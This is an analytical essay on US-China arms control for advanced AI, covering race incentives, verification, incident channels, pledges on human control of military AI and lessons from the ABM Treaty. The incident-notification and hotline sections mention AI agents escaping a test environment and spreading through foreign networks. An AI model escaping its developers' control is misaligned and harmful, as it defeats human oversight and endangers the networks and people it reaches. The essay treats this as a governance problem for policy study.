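In the same collection, Miles Brundage gives reasons to think that hurrying does raise the risk. By 2025, outside testers had only a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage expected AI to do almost all computer-based work better and more cheaply than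 people by the end of 2027. If the wait is that short, there is less to gain by hurrying.

Kreps also assumes that rivals can see roughly how fast each other's AI is advancing. The suggested ways to ensure this are tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. A treaty would rely on the same methods, so Kreps's argument is against slowing down but not necessarily against an agreement.

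### An "AI cartel" in place of a treaty

The collection's editors say its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the problem to how much inspectors would learn. An inspector at a nuclear power plant finds out little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can risk letting inspectors in. Military and civilian AI, however, look almost identical and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see algorithms, data and plans for using them, which would reveal military and commercial secrets. They call this combination of similarity and widespread use a "dead zone" for arms control.

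They propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI, and use rockets as their historical example. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, for reasons other than arms control, they had put missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack and kept space rockets above ground, which made it easy for observers to tell the two apart.

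An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could deliberately create similar differences. Its members might require every military AI system to carry a cryptographic mark, run on distinctive hardware and produce explanations of its decisions that people can check. They would withhold military AI technology from countries that ignored these standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards on civilian nuclear exports. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to valuable markets.

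The proposal is less intrusive than a treaty, but it is easier to evade than the comparison with rockets suggests. Armies had their own reasons to put missiles in silos, whereas they have good reasons to use commercial AI, which is cheap and improves quickly. A mark would identify only the systems that a government was willing to declare, and a government could evade it by running an unmarked civilian model. The cartel would also do nothing about a civilian project close to superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe worry less about this because they expect no state to gain a lead large enough to exploit, but Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep such a lead.

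### What the two governments have said

President Trump has resisted stronger regulation of AI, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a senior Trump adviser on AI, said China had already rejected a slowdown. Sacks thought the United States could check Soviet compliance, but said that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify." *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the official American aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which leaves little room for a treaty that treats both sides equally.

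The Chinese government objected to Amodei's September essay for different reasons. Its foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global cooperation on AI. The ministry was rejecting an American plan that combined slower development with tighter controls on China, so its statement does not show how China would respond to a slowdown on equal terms. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies.

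The Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. The prediction appears in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a Global Times article. Dodge and Hochberg say much the same about China.

### The report that Washington wants a two-year lead

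In November 2026 *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood 2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper the Express Tribune, reported that American policymakers wanted to extend their country's lead in AI by up to two years before negotiating with China. It names no official or document. Its account of arms control history matches, in places almost word for word, McGuire's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 24 September. The two-year figure matches McGuire's earlier article, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, which says that tighter export controls could widen the lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

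The call for a two-year lead therefore looks like one analyst's advice rather than American policy. McGuire had left government by then, and the May article carries a notice that the views are the author's own. The government agreed to a dialogue with China in September without waiting for a longer lead.

Trump's policy has also been milder than the "maximum pressure" that McGuire recommends. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that Trump had kept controls on the best chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's less advanced H200, and had held back from harsher measures against smuggling. One reason is that China can restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States needs for missiles and drones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as still undecided between making deals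 with China and strictly enforcing controls, and predicts a course between the two.

McGuire thinks the United States can extend its lead because China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that renewed controls had slowed Chinese progress within weeks. But Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries, and the 2026 Stanford AI Index, as quoted by the Global Times, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

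### Whether a lead helps to get an agreement

McGuire wants an agreement eventually and thinks a longer lead will make one possible. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union signed strategic arms treaties either when they were roughly equal or when one side had concluded that it could not win. His main example of the second kind is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford to continue the race. China still believes it can overtake the United States, so in McGuire's view it will not accept serious limits until the gap is wide enough that it no longer believes this.

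The historical pattern is less regular than this suggests. When the two countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. McGuire notes that the United States also had better missile defence technology when it signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, but had concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any defence with cheap missiles. It signed because its lead was of little use, and few people in Washington think a lead in AI is of little use.

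A simple calculation shows what a longer lead would change, using the earlier payoffs of 6 for winning, 0 for a disaster and 4 for an agreement on equal terms, plus 1 for losing. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster for both sides.

| What the two sides believe | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | Who would sign on equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the race is even | 3.15 | 3.15 | Both |
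| Each thinks it has an 80% chance of beating the other | 4.5 | 4.5 | Neither |
| Both think the United States has a 90% chance | 4.95 | 1.35 | China only |
| The same, but both put the chance of disaster at 30% | 3.85 | 1.05 | Both |

The second row is close to McGuire's description of the present. A longer American lead would correct China's optimism and put the two sides in the third row, where China is ready to sign but the United States is not. They could still agree on unequal terms, because a treaty worth 5.5 to the United States and 2.5 to China would leave both better off than racing. So a lead can make an agreement more likely by removing a disagreement about who is winning, but the leader will then demand better terms.

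In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein believe China would refuse terms that kept it permanently in second place. They would have the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain an agreement that slowed both countries. Their plan treats export controls as something to bargain with, whereas McGuire wants to tighten them before any serious bargaining and keep them out of the talks. Keeping them out gives China less to gain by signing.

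The Pentagon pursued an advantage throughout the ABM negotiations, so pursuing one does not rule out a treaty. But building an advantage takes time, and China might strike back before the gap became too wide. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American effort to hold China back could itself start a conflict. The last row of the table points to a quicker way to reach a treaty, without either side first falling further behind. When both sides think a disaster is more likely, even a confident leader prefers equal terms.

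### Political will and verification

Supporters of a treaty can reply that the obstacle is governments' lack of will to make one, not verification. Dodge and Hochberg's own example supports this reply. Other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty but, by Dodge and Hochberg's account, had no political will to enforce it, so better inspections would not have helped.

In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on AI governance. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) says the two countries do not yet agree on which risks are the most serious. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) concedes that Beijing cannot be trusted, but argues that Cold War arms talks never required trust, only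 that both sides recognise that an imperfect agreement was better than none.

McGuire describes how quickly the political will for arms control can appear. Nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union produced nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. He thinks waiting for a similar shock over AI is a gamble on disaster, and that Chinese leaders are more sceptical of arms control partly because they never went through such a crisis.

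The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty shows that political will was not enough to ban all nuclear tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each detect from outside the other's territory. It left underground tests legal because the two governments could not agree on the inspections needed to tell them from earthquakes.

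## The case for smaller agreements first

Some arms control specialists would approach AI as negotiators approached nuclear tests in 1963, by settling what they can and leaving the rest for later. They think rival governments cannot yet agree to limit how capable AI may become, but could agree on narrower questions, such as who may order a nuclear launch or what to do when an AI system accidentally breaks into a foreign network.

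### When arms control succeeds

Lamberth and Scharre studied attempts to control weapons from the papal bans on crossbows to the present, and concluded that an agreement is more likely to succeed the more desirable and feasible it is. Governments find a limit desirable when the weapon's military value is low compared with its "horribleness", which covers cruelty, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting political or military stability. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but most governments have given up only the chemical ones, which are much less useful. This is discouraging for a limit on the most capable AI, which the American and Chinese governments both expect to be extremely useful.

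Whether an agreement is feasible depends on whether the parties can define what they are forbidding, control their own forces well enough to comply, check each other's compliance, and include every country that matters. Failing to meet one of these conditions can be enough to make an agreement fail. The rules in force before the First World War banned poison gas only when projectiles released it, so Germany could argue that releasing chlorine from canisters was legal. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and the restraint both sides had shown towards cities collapsed.

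Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference. Governments broke a binding treaty on gas in the First World War, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. Fear that the other side will respond in kind matters more. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Informal understandings between Washington and Beijing could therefore work, but only where each government can detect the other's violations and respond to them.

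The table applies the test to three candidates. The ratings are not Lamberth and Scharre's own.

| | Human control of nuclear launch | Limits on autonomous weapons | Notification of AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Low, unless leaders fear a surprise attack would kill them | High and rising | Almost none |
| Danger reduced | Nuclear war through a machine's error | Unintended attacks and escalation | Mistaking an accident for an attack |
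| Clarity | Good for the final order, poor for the advice behind it | Varies by weapon | Poor until the parties define an incident |
| Ease of complying | Fairly easy | Hard, because weapons may malfunction | Depends on companies reporting promptly |
| Visibility to the other side | Very low | Some for behaviour, little for software | Low, unless the victim discovers the incident |
| Countries needed | All nuclear-armed states in the end | Many | Two to begin with |

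### Human control of nuclear launch

A leader who keeps machines from launching nuclear weapons benefits whatever other countries do, because nobody wants to start a nuclear war through a software error. Since this is unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a pledge is easy to obtain. But it may change little, because leaders already have a reason to do what it requires. The governments most likely to want automation are those that fear a first strike would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system, in the 1980s to guard against that.

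Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what it means or who would answer for breaking it. An AI system could also shape the decision before anyone gives an order, by selecting the information leaders see and the responses they are offered. People under stress tend to trust a machine's judgement over their own, which psychologists call automation bias, and faster warfare leaves less time to question it. If a computer estimates that an attack is under way and gives a president three options and eight minutes to choose, the president is in the loop but has little independent basis for the choice.

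Kimball proposes that the major nuclear-armed states formally commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could also hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might prevent a system that selects targets for conventional missiles from choosing an enemy's early-warning radar. It would work even if the officers on duty were rushed or too trusting. Kimball also proposes that these states abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would give their leaders more time to think.

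Outsiders could not see whether a government was keeping a pledge or had installed a firebreak. Lamberth and Scharre use limits on AI in nuclear command as their example of a restriction that an adversary probably could not observe, and a binding commitment would be no easier to observe. To prove that a firebreak existed, a government would have to expose some of its most secret systems. But a firebreak protects a government from its own mistakes even if a rival installs none, so talks about how to design one could be useful without inspections.

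### Autonomous weapons and accidents

Autonomous weapons do worst on the test, mainly because armed forces want them so much. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Lamberth and Scharre observe that governments find it easier to ban weapons their forces do not yet rely on. AI is already in use on the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East, so the chance to ban autonomous weapons that early is passing.

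One precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, so the negotiators didn't have to predict how the technology would develop. A rule based on purpose would be much weaker for AI, since the same software can guide a drone to help a wounded soldier or to attack a target. Blinding lasers were also never very valuable, so states gave up little by banning them.

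Rules on visible behaviour look more promising. Lamberth and Scharre suggest an "autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels, based on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It could cover how these vessels behave near other ships, and how armed ones signal that they are about to use force. A captain who knows nothing about another vessel's code can still see whether it keeps its distance. A software update could change the vessel's behaviour overnight, but the other navy could notice at the next encounter.

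Incident notification requires the least of governments. Suppose that the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might have traced the intrusion to the United States and taken it for an attack. A denial alone would have done little to persuade them otherwise, because an attacker would also deny it. A message identifying the computers the agents were using, along with help in shutting them down, would have been far more convincing. The American government could have sent such a message only if OpenAI had told it promptly, so a channel between governments also needs domestic rules for companies to report incidents.

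### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Biden and President Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. The first talks, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without an agreement. That November, the two presidents agreed on a much narrower subject, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks cites the White House account of the meeting for these words. They cover only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI for warning, intelligence and planning.

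AI was on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the two leaders signed no new deals, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). *China Economy* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was ahead.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more. Before it, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents that affected national security. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government's account said the two countries could continue their dialogue and should jointly prevent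 the "misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI "must be kept under human control".

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese account still called it AI. The American usage covers ordinary AI as well as the hypothetical systems that campaigners want to ban, so the dialogue's name does not show that it concerns superintelligence in the campaigners' sense. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A few days later, China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026), a phrase that suggests cooperation more than restraint.

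In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings, but warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

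Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. His words, as given in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contain at least three different rules:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
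- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A drone that found and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. A general could satisfy the third by approving a campaign of 1,000 strikes in one decision. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, says the American government has not explained whether approving a whole operation would be enough. If someone had to approve every strike, at a minute each, 1,000 strikes would take one officer nearly 17 hours, and armed forces that want to act faster than their enemies would resist that.

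No written statement from the talks recorded the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but the public evidence for a rule on military decisions comes from the American side.

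At the summit, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, promised in writing "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI and sets no date for the dialogue. The leaders announced no arms control talks, but Bessent did mention a "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Kimball welcomed the leaders' statement that nobody can win a nuclear war but said "we need much more than rhetoric", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented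 summit* (2026).

Bessent had expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the SI Dialogue, but by early December there was no public report of a separate meeting. Trump and Xi would have another opportunity at the Group of 20 summit in Florida that month.

### Confidence-building measures

Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks two weeks before the Shenzhen summit, argues that the steps agreed in September are confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country and include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of unintended conflict by making rivals more transparent to each other and helping them communicate. Lonergan thinks both governments have reason to want this. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and upset strategic stability.

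The Shenzhen understanding is harder to classify. Lamberth and Scharre count any agreement between states to control the use of a weapon as arms control, even an informal one, so a shared rule against autonomous military operations would qualify. It does not meet Lonergan's criteria, because it has no verification or enforcement. A more important problem than the label is that neither side has said what would count as a violation, so the other has nothing definite to respond to.

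The Cold War record suggests that confidence-building measures can work as their supporters promise. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, and leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. An AI incident channel would serve a similar purpose, letting one side explain a visible and alarming event before the other could misread it.

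The record is much less clear on whether such measures lead to limits. Lamberth and Scharre think one arms control agreement makes others more likely. The campaign against landmines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible, and early agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union encouraged more. The order of events fits this view, since the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty came in 1963, and the agreement on incidents at sea came on 25 May 1972, the day before the ABM Treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis helped prompt both 1963 agreements, so the first need not have caused the second. The ABM Treaty had causes of its own, including satellites that could verify compliance and the low cost of overwhelming a missile defence.

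The ABM Treaty came nine years after the hotline, and in that time the Soviet Union added more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. A similar delay could make a cap on training compute unworkable. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute required for training. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 in nine years, so a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would fit on one. The trend may not last that long, but even three years would cut the number to about 370. Lamberth and Scharre's own history also suggests that progress can be slow, since the great powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 and achieved only modest results.

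A small agreement might take the place of a larger one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and both conducted more nuclear tests after signing it than before. A pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI could likewise calm voters while companies continued to train more powerful models. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit.

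A partial agreement can displace a fuller one only if a fuller one was available. In 1963 the dispute over inspections stood in the way of a complete test ban, and in 2026 neither government is offering to limit its most capable AI, so small agreements are displacing very little for now. They would be more likely to lead to a fuller treaty if they produced something it could use. Shared methods for testing models would help, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until both sides agree on how to measure them. A regular channel for discussing incidents could grow into something like the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission. The pledges on human control contribute less because they do not require either side to measure or disclose anything.

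### Answering the hotline

A hotline works only if both governments answer it, and China has sometimes refused to. In August 2022 it suspended several military channels with the United States to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense. The two countries restored military contacts only after Biden and Xi met that November. The Chinese government withheld communication to show displeasure, so it might do so again in the kind of crisis for which a hotline exists. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, which suggests they know these channels need improvement.

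The United States might not call China to report that an American model had escaped. Officials would have to admit that a leading company had lost control of it, and they might reveal abilities that China did not know about. The company would worry about lawsuits and its share price. Officials would be most tempted to stay silent when they thought China had not noticed, even if the model was still spreading through Chinese networks.

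Even a call that got through might not persuade anyone. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous and blames them for AI-based cyberattacks, so American officials would probably doubt a Chinese message that an attack on an American bank was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The sender would need to include evidence the receiver could check, such as the model's instructions or records of its activity, and both sides would have to agree in advance on what to share.

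Engineers are better placed than presidents to respond to an escaped AI agent, which can do a great deal of damage in the time it takes to arrange a call between leaders. American and Chinese technical staff who handled minor incidents together every week would know whom to contact and what a normal report looked like. China could still order its staff to stop answering, but the sudden silence would at least warn the Americans that something was wrong.

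## Whether the ABM Treaty slowed the nuclear arms race

Whether the ABM Treaty slowed the nuclear arms race depends on which part of the race one means and on what the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) would have done without it. While it was in force, the two countries more than doubled their long-range nuclear warheads and then cut them by more than half. American officials negotiated it for conflicting reasons. Supporters of an AI treaty, of deterrence by sabotage and of a lasting American lead all appeal to the Cold War, and each can find some support in the treaty's history.

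### One treaty for rival purposes

The idea of a treaty came from President Lyndon Johnson's administration in the mid-1960s. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, by the historian John Maurer, Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and a large social programme and did not want to pay for a race in missile defences. He feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences alone, so he and McNamara sought an agreement that would also bind the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders refused at first, and by the time they agreed to talk in 1968, Johnson was about to leave office.

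President Richard Nixon wanted a missile defence. In March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites across the country. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American strengths in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a defence far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted to ban such defences before they upset the nuclear balance. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on money for Safeguard's first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

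Because of the vote, Laird and Packard at the Pentagon concluded that Congress would not soon pay for twelve sites, so they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had approved. Rogers and Smith already wanted very low limits. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle.

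The Pentagon soon regretted the offer. That summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they guarded missile fields in the Midwest, so in 1971 the Americans demanded four sites for every Soviet one. The two delegations argued for most of a year, during which the Americans lowered their demand to two for one. Laird and Packard had meanwhile moved on to a plan for thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos, while the Soviet Union would still be limited to defending Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected the plan because they had concluded that Soviet leaders would accept only equality.

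The ABM negotiations are a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to turn a lead in AI into better treaty terms. Laird and Packard were confident of their country's technological lead in 1971, but a year of bargaining won them no extra sites. They did secure some less visible terms. The United States kept one working site to learn from, its test ranges and the freedom to research new kinds of defence, and it got a withdrawal clause that both Smith's camp and the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary.

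Maurer explains the outcome by separating three purposes of arms control, each of which rests on a different theory of why wars happen.

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What arms control should do | What supporters saw in the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms industries and a culture of militarism | Reduce weapons and weaken the groups that promote them | From the 1980s, a basis for deep cuts in offensive weapons |
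| Stability | Weapons that reward striking first | Limit those weapons | A permanent limit on a dangerous technology |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep those states weaker than their rivals | A way to hold back Soviet defences until America could deploy better ones |

Smith and Laird had opposite hopes, but both could support the same text because it gave Smith limits at once and Laird the means to escape them later. The evidence for this bargain is mostly American because historians have seen far fewer Soviet documents. Soviet leaders may have been seeking an advantage of their own.

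A treaty on AI could win support in the same way. An American official who expected Congress to slow American companies anyway would have the same reason Laird had to want the other side bound too, in this case China, even if they thought the fear of superintelligence was nonsense. But a coalition like that lasts only while each member gains from the treaty.

### More warheads on the same missiles

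In the preamble to the ABM Treaty, the two governments predicted that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms. The table compares that prediction with estimates of strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. The figures for 1972 to 1989 come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, a compilation by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The 2003 figures come from Kristensen and Kile's *World nuclear forces*, which uses a similar but not identical counting method. The table counts bombers as launchers.

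| | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet/Russian launchers | Soviet/Russian warheads | Warheads, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1972 | 2,167 | 7,873 | 2,247 | 2,573 | 10,446 |
| End of 1987 | 2,001 | 13,173 | 2,495 | 10,442 | 23,615 |
| End of 1989 | 1,903 | 12,477 | 2,467 | 11,320 | 23,797 |
| January 2003 | 972 | 5,948 | 991 | 4,852 | 10,800 |

The Soviet figures are less certain than the US ones because Norris and Cochran assume that each missile carried either as many warheads as it could hold or the number that later treaties counted. Their 1997 update changes the Soviet total to 2,550 for 1972 and 11,540 for 1989. The US National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) relies on the same dataset. The Pentagon's published estimates are lower but show the same trend. In them, the two countries' combined total rises from 8,200 in mid-1972 to 16,000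 at the start of 1981.

Between 1972 and 1987 the number of launchers hardly changed, while the number of warheads more than doubled. The cause was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. Older missiles carried one warhead, or a cluster that fell around a single target. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small final stage that changes course between releases, so that each warhead goes to a different target. American submarines had 656 missile tubes in both 1970 and 1978, but the number of warheads in them rose from 656 to 5,120. The Soviet Union had fewer land-based intercontinental missiles in 1987 than in 1972, but about four times as many warheads on them.

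MIRVs also brought back the danger the ABM Treaty was meant to remove. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo to be sure of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500, and the victim still has 500 left. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Each side would then gain by striking first, even though neither has defences. Missiles on submarines reduce the danger because the attacker cannot aim at them in the same way.

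Alongside the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement on offensive weapons. It froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. A cap on training compute could fail in the same way. It would limit compute, which inspectors can measure, and developers would look for ways to get more capability from the compute they were allowed.

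### What might have happened without the treaty

People who credit the ABM Treaty with slowing the arms race may mean that it prevented a race in defences, slowed the race in offensive weapons, or made later cuts possible. The evidence is best for the first claim. Laird wanted twelve sites and then thousands of interceptors, but for thirty years neither country built a nationwide system.

Even so, opposition in Congress and poor technology also held back missile defences. The Senate had nearly stopped Safeguard before the treaty existed, and Congress later closed the one American site that the treaty allowed, so for most of the treaty's life the United States had fewer interceptors than its limit. The limit was partly responsible, because a hundred interceptors were hardly worth their cost against thousands of warheads. The technology was also poor. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically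 and Financially Infeasible* puts American spending on missile defence over about seventy years at more than $500 billion in 2025 dollars, and says that no system has demonstrated the ability to stop even one long-range missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack.

Without the treaty, the United States would therefore most likely have had a stop-start missile defence programme that depended on each year's vote in Congress, while the Soviet Union ran a programme of unknown size. That race would have been smaller than the one McNamara feared, but planners on both sides would still have prepared for the worst case.

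The claim that the treaty slowed the offensive arms race is much weaker. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the two countries together added about 750 warheads a year in the five years before the end of 1972, then about 920 a year in the next five, 870 in the five after that, and 840 in the five up to 1987. Growth slowed in percentage terms because the totals were larger, but the yearly additions stayed above the pre-treaty rate. American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. After the treaty capped those defences at a hundred interceptors, the number of warheads on American submarines still more than doubled in six years. Planners evidently had other uses for them, such as covering more targets.

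The totals could still have grown faster without the treaty. If the United States had built all twelve Safeguard sites with 100 interceptors at each, it would have had 1,200 interceptors. In the earlier example of two rivals with 5,000 warheads each, the side without a shield needed eight new warheads for every interceptor if only one in ten of its warheads survived a first strike. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have wanted 9,600 more warheads. It would have needed only 960 if it had put them on submarines the Americans could not find. The actual Soviet increase from 1972 to 1987 was about 7,900. The treaty may therefore have prevented an increase larger than the actual one, or only about an eighth as large, and it is impossible to tell which from the warhead counts.

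In 1972 the American government warned that it might withdraw from the treaty if there were no fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. Five years later there were no such limits and the combined total had risen by 44%, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

### A radar in Siberia and weapons in space

In the 1980s each government accused the other of undermining the treaty. The United States complained about the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which stood far inland and faced the wrong way. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the radar violated the treaty. This was the most serious violation that either side proved, but the radar never became part of a nationwide defence. The violation did more damage to negotiations on offensive weapons, because American opponents of arms control could cite it as proof that the Soviet Union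 cheated. Eric Edelman's 2021 brief for CSBA, a defence research centre in Washington, calls the Soviet Union's decision to correct its compliance record a prerequisite for the agreements that followed.

Soviet complaints centred on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that President Reagan announced in March 1983. It aimed to develop a shield against a full-scale missile attack, using technologies such as lasers and placing some weapons in orbit. The treaty allowed research on such weapons, but Article V banned developing and testing space-based defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty, known as the "broad" reading.

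The argument was about the word "currently", which introduces the list of interceptors, launchers and radars in Article II's definition of an ABM system. On the traditional or "narrow" reading, the list only gives examples, so Article V applies to anything in space that is meant to stop strategic missiles, including lasers. On the broad reading, the list is part of the definition, so Article V applies only to the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. A laser would then be covered only by the agreed statement on "other physical principles", which calls for discussion of limits but doesn't mention tests. Under this reading, the United States could test a laser in orbit but could not deploy one without Soviet agreement.

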